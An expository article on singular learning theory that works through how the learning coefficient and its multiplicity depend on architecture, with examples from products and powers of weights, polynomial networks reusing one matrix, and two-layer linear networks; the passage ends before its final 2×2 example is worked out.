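# How one function gets different learning coefficients under different architectures: worked examples

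## What is a learning coefficient, and what does it belong to?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it using algebraic geometry. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which overstates the complexity of models with such redundancies. Singular learning theory instead uses the learning coefficient, λ, a positive rational number that depends on both the function the model has to learn and the way its weights encode functions.

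### Models, weights and the average extra loss

A model is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters. In regression with a neural network, the parameters are the weights w, and the model treats the observed value y as the network's output f(x, w) on input x plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The parameter-function map sends each w to the function f(·, w). Two architectures can compute exactly the same set of functions through different maps, and each map is then a different parametrization of that set. Bayesian inference also needs a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior.

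The true function f₀ generates the data: y is f₀(x) plus noise. Assume that the model can express it, so that at least one setting of the weights computes f₀. The loss at w is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, which for unit Gaussian noise is ½(y − f(x, w))² plus a constant. Put y = f₀(x) + ε into this and average over the noise ε. The cross term vanishes, and ½(f₀(x) − f(x, w))² + ½ remains. The true function itself has a loss of ½ on the same scale. The average extra loss at w is the difference:

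K(w) = ½ · average over inputs x of (f(x, w) − f₀(x))²

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual statistical measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here compares the truth with the model at w. It is zero exactly at the weights where the network agrees with f₀ on the inputs that occur, and these weights are called the perfect fits. A classical model has one perfect fit, but in a neural network the perfect fits usually form curves and surfaces, which can cross one another.

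### The volume law

Let V(δ) be the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < δ. As δ shrinks towards zero, so does V(δ), and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the form in which it does so:

V(δ) ~ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a positive constant.

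For one weight w with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and K = w², the condition K < δ means |w| < √δ, so V(δ) = √δ, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With d weights and K = w₁² + … + w_d², the set K < δ is a ball of radius √δ. Its volume is proportional to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2, half the parameter count. This is the classical value, and it holds for every ordinary model with a single perfect fit and a loss that curves upward in all directions around it, because the model's low-loss sets are ellipsoids.

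λ can be below d/2 for two reasons. First, a weight may have no effect near the solution. In episode 31 of Filan's interview series, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a loss in ten variables that is a sum of eight squares. Two directions are free, so the coefficient is 8/2 = 4. Second, a weight's effect may be weaker than quadratic. If K = w⁴, then K < δ means |w| < δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. There is only one perfect fit, but the set of nearly perfect fits is much wider than for w². At δ = 10⁻⁸, it is the interval |w| < 0.01, compared with |w| < 0.0001 for w².

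*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same fact in terms of description length. When m = 1, halving the tolerated error δ shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying the smaller set takes λ more bits.

The multiplicity needs a loss with two weights. Let K = a²b², with a and b uniform between −1 and 1. The condition K < δ means |ab| < t with t = √δ. For |a| ≤ t every b qualifies, and for larger |a| the fraction of qualifying b is t/|a|. Adding up over a gives

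V(δ) = t + t · log(1/t) = √δ · (1 + ½ log 1/δ)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is that of a single squared weight, and the logarithm records the extra volume where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross. Logarithms fade slowly. Watanabe also writes λ as the limit of log V(δ) / log δ, and for this loss the ratio is 0.31 at δ = 10⁻⁴ and still only 0.40 at δ = 10⁻¹².

### From volume to free energy and prediction

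The volume law matters to a Bayesian because it fixes how well the model as a whole accounts for the data. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to n data points, averaged over the prior. A lower F means a preferred model. Dividing out the probability that the true function gives to the data leaves an integral over the weights of roughly exp(−nK(w)), weighted by the prior. Weights with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, and weights with K below 1/n contribute nearly in full. The integral therefore behaves like V(1/n), which is c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

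F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

Here L is the average loss of the true function on the n data points. When V(δ) is exactly c·δ^λ, the integral of exp(−nK) is c·Γ(λ+1)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, so the rough argument is off only by a constant factor. The hard step is replacing the loss on a finite sample with its average K. Watanabe proves that the sampling noise affects only the bounded term. For an ordinary model, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, with its classical penalty of (d/2) log n.

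The learning coefficient λ also determines, to leading order, how well a Bayesian predicts. If we average the model's predictions over the posterior after n data points, the expected extra loss on a new point is about λ/n. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches the reason. The expected extra loss after n points equals the expected rise in free energy from n points to n + 1, and λ log(n+1) − λ log n is close to λ/n. The multiplicity adds a correction of order 1/(n log n), which is negligible by comparison. This argument is incomplete because the free energy also has a bounded remainder, which could in principle change by a comparable amount between n and n + 1. Watanabe instead obtains λ/n by expanding the prediction error itself. The result applies to the posterior average, and a single trained network can do worse.

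These formulas hold under the assumptions that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, the weights range over a bounded, closed set, and the model contains the true function. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe the extension to dependent data as an open research direction. If a singular model does not contain the true function, the free energy can behave differently.

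If the prior is positive at the perfect fits, its exact shape affects c but not λ or m, because near each such point the prior lies between two positive constants (Aoyagi 2025, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*). A prior that vanishes at the perfect fits does change λ. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the model's sensitivity to its parameters, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 in singular models under this prior.

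K also has to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series in the weights. Polynomial and tanh networks satisfy this under mild conditions on the inputs. ReLU networks have kinks, so they need a separate argument. The formulas describe the limit of large n and do not give the size of the bounded term at any particular n.

### Three rules for calculating λ

In simple networks, a few rules give λ and often m without heavy algebra. These rules are used with a comparison principle from Watanabe's review: if one loss is at most a constant multiple of another, its λ is no larger. Two losses within constant factors of each other therefore have the same λ. They also have the same m, because a constant factor in δ changes only c. Aoyagi uses this to remove the inputs from the problem. When f(x, w) is a polynomial in x and the inputs have positive density over some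 region, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared differences between the network's coefficients and the true ones. For a straight line ax + b with true coefficients a₀ and b₀, K can therefore be replaced by (a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)².

The monomial rule covers losses that are products. If

K = w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂) · … · w_j^(2k_j)

with distinct weights and whole numbers k of at least 1, then λ is the smallest of the values 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of weights that attain it. The proof takes a few lines. For w uniform between −1 and 1, the quantity T = −log|w| exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so T follows an exponential distribution. The condition K < δ says that 2k₁T₁ + … + 2k_jT_j exceeds log 1/δ. Each term in this sum is exponential with decay rate 1/(2kᵢ), and the tail of a sum of independent exponentials decays at the slowest of the rates. If m terms share the slowest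 rate, the tail picks up a polynomial factor of degree m − 1. Written in terms of δ, that is the volume law. So a²b⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1, the value of λ that Lau and colleagues give for this loss.

Few losses are already monomials, but Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of variables can bring any analytic K into this form near each perfect fit. The change distorts volume. If the volume element in the new variables has factors |uᵢ|^(hᵢ), the candidate values become (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ), and λ is the smallest of them over all the pieces of the new space. For K = w₁² + w₂², set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²) and the area element is |u| du dv, so the candidate is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the disc picture.

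The addition rule says that if K = K₁(u) + K₂(v) and the two parts have no weights in common, then λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. Aoyagi proves this as Theorem 5. Roughly, the rule holds because the exponential of a sum is a product, so in the integral behind the free energy the factors n^(−λ₁) and n^(−λ₂) multiply, as do their powers of log n. For example, the loss a²b² + c² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

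The codimension bound depends only on the shape of the set of perfect fits. Codimension is the number of independent conditions that define a set, so a curve in three-dimensional space has codimension 2. Near a smooth piece of codimension s, we can choose coordinates so that s of them vanish on the piece and the others run along it. K is zero on the piece and never negative, so it grows at most quadratically with the distance from the piece. The set K < δ then contains a tube with radius proportional to √δ and volume proportional to δ^(s/2), so λ ≤ s/2. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) states the bound in this form and credits it to Watanabe. If the set of perfect fits has pieces of several codimensions, the smallest gives the sharpest bound.

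Equality holds near a smooth piece if K grows quadratically in every direction away from it. Deep linear networks, whose output is a product of weight matrices, attain the bound even where the set is not smooth. In general the bound can be loose, as in an example from Kurumadani. The model is a mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each, and its three parameters are the two success probabilities and the mixing proportion. The data come from a single binomial with success probability 1/2. When both success probabilities equal 1/2, the mixing proportion has no effect, so the perfect fits near that point form a line of codimension 2, and the bound is λ ≤ 1. But after a change of variables, K behaves like θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so the addition rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which matches the value Kurumadani finds by resolving the singularity.

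Some papers compute the threshold for the functions whose squares add up to K rather than for K itself, so they report 2λ instead of λ, as Graziani (2026) points out in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*.

### Local and global coefficients

Perfect fits of the same model can have different amounts of low-loss volume around them. The local learning coefficient at a setting w₀ of the weights is the exponent in the volume law when V(δ) counts only weights in a small ball around w₀. Lau and colleagues define it at any local minimum of the average loss by replacing K with the increase in loss relative to w₀, so it also applies to solutions that fit imperfectly. The global coefficient, the λ of the free energy formula, is the smallest local value over all perfect fits in the support of the prior, because for small δ, δ^λ is largest when λ is smallest. Any local value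 at a perfect fit is therefore an upper bound on the global one.

Graziani gives the example of a network with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = b·a^r·x^r, where the activation function raises its input to a whole-number power r ≥ 2. Take r = 2 and let the true function be zero. The loss K is then a⁴b² up to a constant factor, and the weights that fit perfectly form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. Near the point a = 1, b = 0, the loss behaves like b², so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Near a = 0, b = 1, it behaves like a⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/4, which is also the global value. Both points compute the zero function, but the strip of weights with loss below δ = 10⁻⁸ is about a hundred times as wide around the second point as around the first.

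### Why the function alone does not fix λ

K combines the squared distance between f and f₀, which depends only on the functions and the inputs, with the map from w to f, which depends on the architecture. The volume V(δ) in the law is a volume of weights. Equivalently, it is the prior probability that the network's function lies within δ of f₀ in squared distance. A smooth, even prior over weights can induce a very uneven prior over functions, and the learning coefficient λ measures how concentrated that induced prior is around f₀. Watanabe therefore assigns λ to the combination of model, prior and true distribution.

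The learning coefficient also depends on the input distribution. The line ax + b has λ = 1 when the inputs are spread over an interval. If every input equals 1, K depends only on the sum a + b, and λ drops to 1/2.

In Graziani's network, when the true function is zero, K is proportional to a^(2r)·b² for general r, so the monomial rule gives λ = 1/(2r). Changing r changes the architecture but not the zero function, whose coefficient is 1/4 for r = 2, 1/6 for r = 3 and 1/20 for r = 10. For every other function the network computes in the interior of its weight domain, the coefficient is 1/2.

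The contrast between zero and the other functions is an instance of a theorem that Graziani proves for polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers. The rank of the parameter-function map at w is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights can move the function. Let k be the dimension of the set of functions that the network can compute. If the rank equals k at every perfect fit, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. So two polynomial networks that compute the same set of functions have the same λ at any function where both meet this condition, and their λ can differ only where some perfect fit has rank below k. In the example, k = 1, and the rank falls to zero at a = 0, where small changes to either weight leave the function unchanged to first order.

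Rewriting the weights does not always change λ. Lau and colleagues prove that the local coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, such as measuring a weight in different units or rotating the weight space. λ can change when a parametrization folds or flattens the weight space near a solution, so that no smooth inverse exists.

The coefficient can be used for two kinds of comparison. In one, the true function, the inputs and the noise stay the same and the architecture changes. Every architecture that contains f₀ has the same nL term in its free energy, so for large n the difference depends on the global λ, or on m if the λ values are equal. The results can be counterintuitive. For example, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found polynomial networks with repeated weights in which λ falls as the number of layers rises. The effect can also be small.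 For the zero function, the networks with r = 2 and r = 3 differ by 1/12 in λ. At a million data points, this changes the free energy by about 1.15, or the probability of the data by a factor of about three, which the bounded term could easily outweigh.

The other comparison is between the local coefficients of different solutions within one model. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior concentrates on those with the smaller local coefficient, and the odds in their favor grow as a power of n. In Graziani's network, for example, the points a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 compute the same function, but the ratio of the posterior weight near the second to the weight near the first grows in proportion to n^(1/4).

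## What changes when one weight is written as a product or a power?

To learn a straight line through the origin, y = cx, a network only has to learn the slope c. It can store c in a single weight, c = θ. It can also pass x through L layers with a separate weight in each, which gives c = w₁·w₂·…·w_L, or through k layers that all reuse one weight, which gives c = θ^k. If every weight lies between −1 and 1 and k is odd, all three networks compute the same functions, the lines with slopes from −1 to 1. If k is even, the third network can't produce negative slopes.

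Let the inputs have an average square of 1, and let c₀ be the true slope. Then K = ½(c − c₀)², so K < δ means that c lies within t = √(2δ) of c₀. In terms of t, the volume law becomes

share of the prior with c within t of c₀ ~ constant · t^(2λ) · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

The coefficient λ is therefore half the exponent of t.

### The zero function

Let c₀ = 0, with a uniform prior on each weight between −1 and 1. For c = θ, the prior probability that |c| < t is t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At a tolerance of t = 0.01, this probability is 0.01.

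For c = θ^k, the condition |c| < t means |θ| < t^(1/k). The share is t^(1/k), so λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1. With k = 3 and a tolerance of 0.01 on the slope, |θ| can be up to about 0.215, so the share is about 0.215.

For c = w₁w₂, the calculation for a²b² in the previous section gives a share of t·(1 + log 1/t). At t = 0.01 this is 0.01·(1 + log 100) = 0.01·5.605, or about 0.056. For L weights, −log|c| is a sum of L independent exponential variables. The chance that such a sum exceeds s is e^(−s)·(1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(L−1)/(L−1)!). With s = log 1/t the share becomes

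t · (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(L−1)/(L−1)!)

For small t the last term dominates, which leaves t·(log 1/t)^(L−1) up to a constant factor. So λ = 1/2 for any number of layers, and m = L.

| Slope c written as | λ | m | Share of prior with c within 0.01 of zero | Share with c within 0.0001 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| w₁w₂ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |
| w₁w₂w₃ | 1/2 | 3 | 0.162 | 0.0053 |
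| w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅ | 1/2 | 5 | 0.512 | 0.048 |
| θ³ | 1/6 | 1 | 0.215 | 0.046 |
| θ⁵ | 1/10 | 1 | 0.398 | 0.158 |

The product of five weights has the same λ as a single weight, but at a tolerance of 0.01 its share of the prior is 51 times as large. It is also larger than the share for θ⁵, although θ⁵ has a λ five times smaller. The share for θ⁵ is larger only at tolerances below about 0.003. Since n data points with unit noise determine the slope to within roughly 1/√n, reaching that tolerance takes about 100,000 data points. With fewer, ranking the two networks by λ alone gives the wrong order, because the powers of the logarithm in the product's share still matter.

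### A nonzero slope

For the true function y = x, we let the weights range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. In the narrower range, a product equals 1 only if every factor is 1 or −1, so the perfect fits would be at corners of the weight domain.

For c = θ, the slopes within t of 1 fill an interval of width 2t out of 4, a share of t/2. For c = θ³, a small change in θ near 1 changes c three times as much, so the share is about t/6. For c = w₁w₂, the perfect fits form a hyperbola, and the product has probability density (1/8)·log(4/|c|), which is 0.173 at c = 1, so the share is about 0.35·t. At t = 0.01 the three shares are 0.005, 0.0017 and 0.0035. Each is proportional to t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 in all three cases. The same holds for any L and k, because the set where w₁·…·w_L = 1 is smooth and c changes at a nonzero rate as the weights move off it.

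This agrees with Graziani's theorem that λ is half the dimension of the function class wherever the parameter-function map has full rank. The class here has dimension 1, and at any nonzero slope some small change in the weights moves c to first order.

The domain of the weights can change λ. Suppose there are two layers with weights between −1 and 1, and write w₁ = 1 − a and w₂ = 1 − b with a, b ≥ 0. Near the corner (1, 1), 1 − w₁w₂ is close to a + b, and the region where a + b < t is a triangle of area t²/2. There is a second such triangle at (−1, −1), so together they cover about t²/4 of the square, or 0.000025 at t = 0.01. The exponent of t is now 2, so λ = 1. With L layers, the corner regions have volume proportional to t^L, so λ = L/2, the classical value for L weights. Graziani's argument uses the general fact that restricting the weights to one side of a boundary can raise the local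 coefficient but never lower it.

### Reused weights and separate weights

Setting w₁ = w₂ = … = w_L = θ turns the network with c = w₁·…·w_L into the network with c = θ^L. This constraint removes L − 1 weights and lowers λ at the zero function from 1/2 to 1/(2L). The coefficient falls because the geometry changes, not because there are fewer weights.

In the network with separate weights, suppose all the weights shrink together, each equal to s. The slope is then s^L and K is proportional to s^(2L), exactly as for the reused weight, so the loss is equally flat along this direction. But all L weights are smaller than s in only a fraction s^L of the weight domain, while a single reused weight is smaller than s in a fraction s of its domain. The smaller volume cancels the effect of the flatness on the learning coefficient. In the notation of the previous section, set w₁ = u and wᵢ = u·vᵢ for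 the other weights. Then K is proportional to u^(2L)·v₂²·…·v_L², the volume element carries a factor |u|^(L−1), and the candidate value for u is (L − 1 + 1)/(2L) = 1/2. Each vᵢ also has the value 1/2, so L candidates tie and m = L.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) tests a numerical method on these scalar products of L weights, for L from 2 to 5. The method moves the weights along a chosen direction and estimates the direction's order, which is the whole number k for which K grows like the 2k-th power of the distance moved. A single direction of order k contributes a coefficient of 1/(2k). The direction in which all the weights shrink together has order L, so its coefficient of 1/(2L) is below the true value. Each separate weight has order 1 and so a coefficient of 1/2. The method checks whether fixing one weight rescales the effect of another, which happens when their zero sets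 cross. If so, it takes the smallest of the weights' coefficients and counts how many weights tie for it. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = L at all four depths, matching the known formula.

Networks can also reuse some weights and not others. If a network uses weights θ₁, θ₂, … k₁, k₂, … times, then c = θ₁^(k₁)·θ₂^(k₂)·… and the monomial rule gives λ = 1/(2k), where k is the largest exponent and m is the number of weights with that exponent. A three-layer network that shares its first two weights has c = θ²w, with λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A five-layer network that uses one weight twice and another three times has λ = 1/6 and m = 1. A nine-layer network that uses each of three weights three times has λ = 1/6 and m = 3. Shirodkar's method gives the same λ and m for losses with the exponents of the five-layer and nine-layer networks. The most reused weight therefore determines λ, and adding layers with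 their own weights changes at most the multiplicity.

These examples also show that a drop in rank allows a smaller learning coefficient λ but does not guarantee one. The parameter-function map has rank zero both when two or more separate weights are zero and when the reused weight θ is zero, but λ falls below 1/2 only for the reused weight.

### A flat prior on weights is a prior on functions

All three networks start from a flat prior on their weights, but they spread that prior over slopes very differently. For c = θ³ with θ uniform between −1 and 1, the share of slopes with |c| < t is t^(1/3). Differentiating, and splitting the result equally between positive and negative slopes, gives the density

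p(c) = (1/6) · |c|^(−2/3)

When θ is uniform on [−1, 1], the density of c = θ³ is infinite at c = 0. Half of the prior falls on slopes between −1/8 and 1/8, because |θ| < 1/2 with probability 1/2. For c = w₁w₂ the density is ½·log(1/|c|), which is also infinite at zero but grows much more slowly, and half of the prior lies within 0.19 of zero. For a product of L separate weights the density is (log 1/|c|)^(L−1)/(2·(L−1)!). The density of w₁w₂ also grows in proportion to log(1/|c|) near zero when both weights have standard normal priors, so the logarithm does not come from the sharp edges of the uniform prior.

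A model that stores c in one weight with the prior (1/6)·|c|^(−2/3) assigns the same probability to every possible data set as a model that uses c = θ³ with a flat prior on θ, so the two have the same free energy and the same λ. The parametrization has an effect only through the prior it induces on functions. For this one-dimensional class, the induced prior density near the true slope c₀ behaves like |c − c₀|^(2λ−1) times (log 1/|c − c₀|)^(m−1). The density is infinite at c₀ when λ is below 1/2, and finite and positive when λ = 1/2 and m = 1. It falls to zero when λ is above 1/2, as in the corner example, where the density ½·log(1/|c|) is zero at c = 1.

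The earlier result that the shape of the prior leaves λ unchanged does not apply here, because the prior |c|^(−2/3) is unbounded near the perfect fit at c = 0. In the rule λ = (h + 1)/(2k), such a prior acts like a volume factor. Since K is proportional to c², k = 1, and the prior gives h = −2/3. Therefore λ = (1/3)/2 = 1/6, as before.

The Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. For c = θ^k it equals k²·θ^(2(k−1)), which vanishes at θ = 0 when k is at least 2. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proves for a general class of models that the rate at which the Fisher information vanishes determines the order k of a direction, so one can find its contribution 1/(2k) without changing variables. For c = θ³ the information is 9θ⁴, so 2(k − 1) = 4, which gives k = 3 and a contribution of 1/6.

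Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which here is |θ|^(k−1). This gives h = k − 1, so λ = k/(2k) = 1/2 for every k. It also makes the prior on the slope c uniform again. Jeffreys' prior doesn't work for a product of two or more separate weights, because the weights can change without changing the product. The determinant of the Fisher information is therefore zero everywhere, and so is the prior.

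The induced prior also explains why the posterior can favour the zero function over functions with other slopes, an effect that grows with the amount of data.

### Exact values for polynomial networks that repeat one matrix

The rule λ = 1/(2k) for a weight used k times has a richer counterpart in networks that reuse a whole weight matrix. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues studied networks with two inputs, two outputs and L layers, in which every layer uses the same matrix W and an activation between layers raises each entry to the power r. The matrix depends on two parameters:

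W has rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²)

The true function is zero, which the network computes at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, and they calculated the local learning coefficient at that point. The network has two parameters at every depth, so the classical value would always be 1.

The calculation first follows Aoyagi in replacing K with the sum of the squared coefficients of the output polynomials, which gives a polynomial H in θ₁ and θ₂. Finding λ by hand quickly becomes hard, since H has very high degree at depth 5. The algorithm instead uses the Newton polygon of H. It marks the point (α, β) for each term θ₁^α·θ₂^β in H, adds everything above and to the right of each marked point, and takes the convex hull. The diagonal through the origin enters this region at some point (N, N), and the first guess is λ = 1/N.

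The guess agrees with the rules of the previous section. For a single term θ₁^α·θ₂^β, the diagonal enters the region at N = max(α, β), so 1/N matches the monomial rule. For θ₁^α + θ₂^β, the boundary is the segment from (α, 0) to (0, β). The diagonal crosses it where N/α + N/β = 1, so 1/N = 1/α + 1/β, which matches the addition rule.

The guess can be too large when terms on the boundary cancel along a curve. To detect this, the algorithm finds the roots of the polynomial formed by the terms on each edge of the polygon. If no root repeats more than N times, the guess is correct. Otherwise it shifts one variable so that the curve of cancellation becomes a coordinate axis, draws the new polygon and repeats the test.

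Depth 1 shows each step. The network computes Wx, whose coefficients are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² twice, and θ₂². So

H = (θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴

The lowest terms lie on the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The diagonal crosses it at N = 1, and the first guess is λ = 1. But the terms on this segment form the square (θ₁ + θ₂)², which has a double root, and 2 is greater than N. Setting u = θ₁ + θ₂ gives

H = u² + 2θ₁⁴ + (u − θ₁)⁴

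The boundary now runs from (0, 2), for u², to (4, 0), for θ₁⁴. The diagonal crosses it where N/4 + N/2 = 1, so N = 4/3 and λ = 3/4. The edge terms u² + 3θ₁⁴ have no repeated root, so the procedure stops.

A direct argument confirms the value. For small u, the term (u − θ₁)⁴ is at most 8u² + 8θ₁⁴, so H lies between u² + θ₁⁴ and 10·(u² + θ₁⁴). The change from θ₂ to u preserves area, so the addition rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The 1/2 comes from the sum of the parameters, which has a quadratic effect on the loss, and the 1/4 comes from the remaining direction, which has a quartic effect.

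Repeated shifting was known before, but it does not always end. For example, (θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ − θ₁)² is the square of a function that vanishes along the smooth curve θ₂ = θ₁ + θ₁² + θ₁³ + …, and its λ is 1/2. Each shift removes one term of the infinite series, and the successive guesses 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, … approach 1/2 without reaching it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that if H has degree d₁ in θ₁ and d₂ in θ₂, fewer than (d₂ + ½)·d₁ shifts are enough. If a root still repeats too often at that stage, λ is 1 divided by the root's multiplicity. In this example the limit is five and the root is double, so λ = 1/2. The algorithm therefore always stops, and they believe it is the first to compute λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables.

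These are the exact values they obtained, where a dash marks a run that did not finish within an hour:

| Activation power r | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | – |
| 4 | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | – | – |

The depth-1 value does not depend on r because a single layer has no activation. With r = 2, tightening the tolerance on K by a factor of 10⁸ shrinks the volume of weights that meet it by a factor of about a million at depth 1, but only about 1.6 at depth 5. Sampling estimates for the same networks were lower than the exact values.

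### The pattern in the exact values

Every value in the table fits the formula λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)). Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report this as a pattern in the computed values, not as a theorem. The formula simplifies to λ = (3/4)/D, where D = (r^L − 1)/(r − 1) = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1), so λ is the depth-1 value divided by D.

D counts how many times the matrix W enters the output as a factor. If we multiply every entry of W by s, the first layer's output is multiplied by s, the activation turns this factor into s^r, the second layer multiplies by s again, and so on. At depth L the output is multiplied by s^D. The scalar version uses one weight θ in every layer and computes θ^D times a power of x, with λ = 1/(2D). This is the rule for a reused weight with k = D. The two-parameter networks have λ = 3/(4D).

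For this matrix, the scaling also gives a short proof of the formula at every depth and every r. Let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals H at depth 1. At depth L, H equals ‖W‖^(2D) times the value of H for the rescaled matrix W/‖W‖. If this second factor stays between two positive constants when θ₁ and θ₂ are small, then H has the same λ as ‖W‖^(2D). The condition ‖W‖^(2D) < δ means ‖W‖² < δ^(1/D), so the volume shrinks like δ^((3/4)/D), which matches the formula.

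The upper constant exists because no entry of W/‖W‖ exceeds 1 in size. The lower constant exists unless W/‖W‖ can approach a matrix for which the network computes zero, so we need to check the possible limits as θ₁ and θ₂ go to zero:

- If θ₁ + θ₂ is much larger than θ₁², the limit has 1 or −1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The network then computes a power of x₁, up to sign.
- If θ₁ + θ₂ is close to τ·θ₁² for some number τ, then θ₂² is close to θ₁², and the limit is a multiple of the matrix with rows (τ, 1) and (1, 1). For τ different from 1 this matrix is invertible, so neither it nor the activation can turn a nonzero vector into zero. For τ = 1 all entries are positive, and positive inputs give positive outputs.

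None of these limits computes the zero function, so the lower constant exists.

Other matrices can break the pattern. Let W have rows (θ₁², θ₂) and (0, θ₁²). At depth 1, H = θ₂² + 2θ₁⁴ and λ is again 3/4. But with r = 2 and depth 3, the output for small θ₁ and fixed nonzero θ₂ is close to θ₁⁶·θ₂⁴·x₂⁴ in the first coordinate and negligible in the second. K then behaves like θ₁¹², so λ is at most 1/12, below the formula's 3/28. The formula fails because, on the line θ₁ = 0, the first layer's output is nonzero only in the first coordinate, while the next layer uses only the second.

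Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest that weight reuse is the likely cause of the fall in λ with depth. In the scalar version, most of the fall comes from the activation. If each layer has its own weight, the activation raises the first weight to the power r^(L−1), and the monomial rule gives λ = 1/(2·r^(L−1)). With five separate weights and no activation, λ is 1/2. Adding the activation with r = 2 lowers it to 1/32, a factor of 16, and sharing one weight across all layers lowers it further to 1/62, a factor of less than two.

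Depth also changes which functions these networks can compute, unlike in the case of the line y = cx. At depth L, every term of the output has degree r^(L−1) in the inputs. With r = 2, a network computes linear functions at depth 1, quadratic functions at depth 2 and polynomials of degree 16 at depth 5. Networks of different depths have only the zero function in common, so the table compares architectures at that function alone. At other functions, the learning coefficient need not fall with depth. For example, at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 with r = 2, small changes in the two parameters move the network's coefficients in two independent directions at both depth 1 and depth 2, so the local learning coefficient has its classical value of 1 in both cases.

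## What does a second linear layer do to the coefficient?

A network without activation functions computes a linear map y = Bx, where B is an N × M matrix for M inputs and N outputs. The network can store the MN entries of B directly, or it can store B as a product W₂W₁, where W₁ maps the inputs to H hidden values and W₂ maps the hidden values to the outputs. Statisticians call the two-matrix model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of the product (its number of linearly independent columns) cannot exceed H. The slope c = w₁w₂ is the case M = N = H = 1, where the second layer leaves λ at 1/2 and only raises the multiplicity. With more inputs and outputs, the second layer can also change λ.

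Suppose the inputs vary in all M directions. As before, we can then replace K with the sum of squared differences between the entries of the network's matrix and those of the true matrix B₀. With one matrix, this sum has MN squares, one for each weight, so λ = MN/2 and m = 1 for every B₀. With two matrices, the sum is ‖W₂W₁ − B₀‖², and λ depends on H and on the rank of B₀.

Bias weights, which add a constant to each unit, do not affect the comparison. In a linear network they combine into a single constant vector added to the N outputs, and Aoyagi shows that they increase λ by N/2 at any depth.

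### Counting conditions for the zero map

Let the true map be zero, so the perfect fits are the pairs of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0. If W₁ has rank k, we can count the conditions on each matrix separately.

- **W₁ has rank k.** Choose k independent columns freely. Each of the other M − k columns must lie in the k-dimensional space that these columns span inside the H-dimensional hidden space. That is H − k conditions per column, or (M − k)(H − k) in total.
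- **W₂ sends everything that W₁ can produce to zero.** Each of the N rows of W₂ must be perpendicular to k independent directions, which makes Nk conditions.

The perfect fits with this k therefore have codimension (M − k)(H − k) + Nk. Here k can be any whole number from 0 to the smaller of M and H, and the k with the fewest conditions gives the sharpest codimension bound. For linear networks the bound is exact, as Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, prove for any number of layers. So for the zero map

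λ = ½ · the minimum over k of (M − k)(H − k) + Nk

If H is at least M, k = M is allowed and gives MN conditions, the same number as for one matrix. If H is smaller than M, k = H gives NH conditions, which is fewer than MN. The second layer can therefore lower the coefficient of the zero map but never raise it.

### Two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs

The smallest square case shows where the saving comes from. One 2×2 matrix has four weights and λ = 2. The two-layer network has eight weights, and the count is:

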